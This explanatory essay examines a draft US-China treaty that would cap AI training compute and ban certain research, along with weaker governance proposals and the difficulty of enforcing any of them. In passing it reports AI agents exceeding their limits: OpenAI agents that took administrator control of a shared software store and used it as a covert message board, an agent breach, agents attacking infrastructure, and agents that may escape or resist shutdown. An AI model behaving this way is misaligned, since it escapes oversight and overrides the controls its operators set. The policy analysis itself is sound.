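| Training run | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| New model | Above 10^22, up to 10^24 | Advance approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10^23 | Banned |

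The limit of 10^24 training operations is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and 50 to 100 existing models were already over the limit. People could keep using those models, partly because nobody can recall weights that developers have released to the public.

Before a run in the monitored range, a developer would have to report its code, data and planned compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions, even above 10^24, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

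Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and move them if necessary. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would monitor the facilities, and the technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but would have to switch the chips off if inspectors couldn't rule out banned training.

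The chip limit reinforces the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could train small models but would need years to break the ban.

Better algorithms could make limits on compute ineffective, so the treaty would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

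An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the whole Council must agree to each of these inspections, so either government could block one at its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft encourages both countries to use. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

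Enforcement would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" in any country, whether or not it had joined the treaty. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member that did so would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

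The treaty has no end date, and its articles don't set conditions for lifting the ban. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. Permanently loosening the limits would require both the United States and China to agree.

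### How a compute limit wears away

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The treaty's limit is 100 times lower than that. But Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run at the treaty's limit would produce today's 10^26-level capability after

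log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

Scher and colleagues assume a threefold annual improvement, which gives 4.2 years. Either way, training with less compute also makes a secret project easier to hide. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train a model in about four months that is as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today.

| Sixfold progress | Threefold progress | Operations needed | H100s needed | Could authorities find them? |
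|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Now | 10^26 | 10,000 | Probably |
| 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 10^25 | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 10^24 | 100 | With difficulty |
| 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 10^23 | 10 | Owners need not declare them |

The technical body could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but after 2.6 years of sixfold progress the limit would be 10^22, which 16 undeclared H100s can reach in a week. The body would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

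The draft treaty addresses this mainly by banning research. If the ban slowed progress to 20% a year, the hundredfold gap would last about 25 years, and even at 50% a year it would last about 11. The technical body would also test models from the monitored range to see whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute. The body's director could then tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change.

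Progress is sometimes too sudden for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten the 2.6 years to about 1.5.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that the figure covers most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more. That affects how soon a limit would fail to contain the best models, but it is less reassuring about the others, since a model can be dangerous without being the best.

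Models that already exist are a more immediate problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing AI didn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, METR guessed that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Agents on permitted chips could now do much of the research that the treaty forbids people to do, and it is harder to check what a running model is working on than whether someone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues claimed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if adopted in 2025, and warned that delay would weaken it.

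OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure. As Kaplan explains, each company would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. The company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. A limit on loss stays just as strict when pretraining gets cheaper, because loss measures the result of training. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit while its agents became much more capable.

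### Proposals that ask for less

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but left open when to use them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe one such tool, which would require each company to log every job on its chips and publish the share of its compute used to make AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They think companies could cheat a basic version, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. A limit on the share would still allow capability research to grow, because a company that made this cut but increased its total compute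 3.3-fold would be doing as much of that research as before.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems, a principle the Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham hopes to secure a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

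Incident reporting would have been useful in 2026, when Australian authorities learned of an OpenAI agent's breach about three months late. The promise of control is harder to keep, and a government could sign the compact in good faith without knowing how to comply. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

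Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, would outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book about AI agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten. The number of possible pairs gives this some support, since any pair might share something that nobody intended. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 or so that communicated at OpenAI in July 2026 could form about 720,000.

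However, a law would have to define a swarm. OpenAI meant those agents to work alone, so a definition based on intended groups would have counted each one separately. A company could also split 1,000 agents into 100 teams of ten, each small enough to be legal, and the teams might still find each other through a shared server. Counting every agent with access to the same systems would close that loophole, but it would also ban useful projects such as Anthropic's 1,000-agent proof team, which worked under close restrictions. The definition may also need to account for speed, since ten very fast agents may be harder to follow than a hundred slow ones.

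The proposals would act on different links in the chain that leads to lock-in:

| Proposal | Link it would cut | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Decisive power, by preventing more capable agents. It would also hinder persistence, since escaped agents would find few large unmonitored clusters. | None yet. It would bind governments that joined. |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None directly, but it would make prevention easier. | None. It is a petition. |
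| Manchester Compact | Persistence, if people notice problems sooner and can intervene. | None yet. G20 declarations are normally political commitments, not law. |
| Davenport's ban | Common action | None, unless a legislature adopts it. |

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is pursuing the treaty before any dedicated AI law of its own. If the negotiations fail, it may have neither a treaty nor a dedicated law.

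### Changing the environment that agents share

None of these proposals would make agents want to behave well, and training them to accept shutdown is still an unsolved problem. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), Ben Bariach and Harry Law argue that even good training wouldn't be enough. In their example, 100 fishing boats hear that whales are ahead, and 90 turn back. The other ten return with a full catch and nobody punishes them, so fewer captains will turn back next time. Bariach and Law expect well-behaved AI agents to face the same pressure, because they will compete with agents that have different values or none. The researchers want people to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives that agents share as in training each model.

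*Institutional AI* (2026) develops a similar idea. It proposes monitoring agents as they run, rewarding or penalising them, and having some of them enforce the rules, so that agents gain more by following the rules than by breaking them. In fishing, for example, if an illegal catch is worth €1,000 and inspectors detect one in five, the fine has to exceed €5,000 to deter a captain who cares only about money.

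Fines work less well on an agent that is about to stop running. Many of the OpenAI agents that volunteered for risky experiments in July 2026 had little to lose, so a penalty would hardly have mattered to them. The company would have to bear the penalty instead, or the environment would have to make the forbidden action impossible. For example, separate storage would have kept OpenAI's agents from turning a shared software store into a message board. OpenAI's later tests also support Bariach and Law, since agents could be far less likely to attack infrastructure when the company changed the instructions and software around them.

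This works best where one organisation controls the whole environment. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* distinguishes that case from shared environments, where several organisations agree on rules but none has authority over every agent. An agent on stolen or privately owned hardware may be outside the rules. Sufficiently capable agents could also break the environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they took administrator control of the store. Shared rules are therefore most useful for the existing models that the draft treaty would leave running, and become less effective as agents become more capable.

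### Would the treaty hold?

Scher and colleagues think large secret projects would be hard to hide, because big data centres need a lot of power and most advanced AI chips come from a few suppliers. But they estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. If the true figure is near 1 million, a government that hid 1% of those chips would have the 10,000 it needed to train a 10^26-operation model in about four months. Chips that reliably report their own use could help, but they may be two to five years away.

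Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found that industry leaders increasingly favoured a slowdown but that none could risk starting one, because a company that slows down alone can expect its competitors to overtake it. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want every country covered, with force used if persuasion fails.

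The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea left. For superintelligence, one failure might be enough to cause irreversible lock-in. Suppose 20 countries each have a 1% chance per year of building it in secret. The chance that none succeeds in 20 years is about 2%. If enforcement cuts each country's yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance that none succeeds rises to 67%.

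Force might achieve that against a weak state. Against a nuclear power, a strike on data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant to prevent, and a clause requiring other members not to see the strike as aggression wouldn't bind the generals under attack. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which the United States and China install switches in each other's data centres, which either side could use to disable the other's permanently. This would make cheating less attractive without requiring an airstrike, if each side trusted that the other couldn't use the switches to attack first.

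The treaty would also prevent people from benefiting from better AI. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and specialised systems, and that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. As a rough calculation, if better AI would save a million lives a year, a 20-year ban would mean 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people, so the ban would be worth it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, counting only people alive now. If AI would save 10 million lives a year, the ban would have to lower the risk by more than 2.5 points. People who expect AI to be a normal technology may doubt that a ban would lower the risk by either amount.

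Companies could try to slow down together without waiting for a treaty. In a New York State Assembly (2026) statement, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. But American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a pact to delay better products. Good intentions are a weak defence, since the Supreme Court in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

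Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this problem, because each company would adopt its limits individually. But a company could then drop its limit when a rival gets ahead. A slowdown required by law would be safer on both counts, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

### Could the enforcers lock in their own power?

The bodies enforcing a treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence everywhere would need great power, and might not give it up. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the chip registers, the monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards.

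The draft treaty gives control to fairly few countries. Amendments take effect when the Council's members agree, and other countries can only make recommendations. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, members can still attack it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

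Even so, the ban would deny the enforcers the main tool for making their power permanent. Finnveden and colleagues' case for an order lasting millions of years depends on AI that can replace every official and soldier. While the ban held, the Council would depend on human inspectors and soldiers, who can refuse orders and eventually retire. Its two members are also rivals, and each can veto the other. The two powers could still dominate others unfairly for a long time, but the usual causes of political change would remain.

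The danger would be greatest when the ban ended. If the Council replaced it with a single approved project, its leaders could be the first to have AI capable of keeping them in power forever, and they would have no legal competitor. Solving alignment would make this worse in one respect, because the AI would reliably do what they wanted.

One safeguard would be to divide authority before that point. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, argues for giving different institutions different powers over populations of AI agents, so that people harmed by an outcome can reach someone able to correct it. The treaty could likewise have separate bodies to set limits, carry out inspections and run any future project. In the present draft, the same two governments approve the inspections, appoint the head of the technical body, amend the rules and judge whether an attack was justified.
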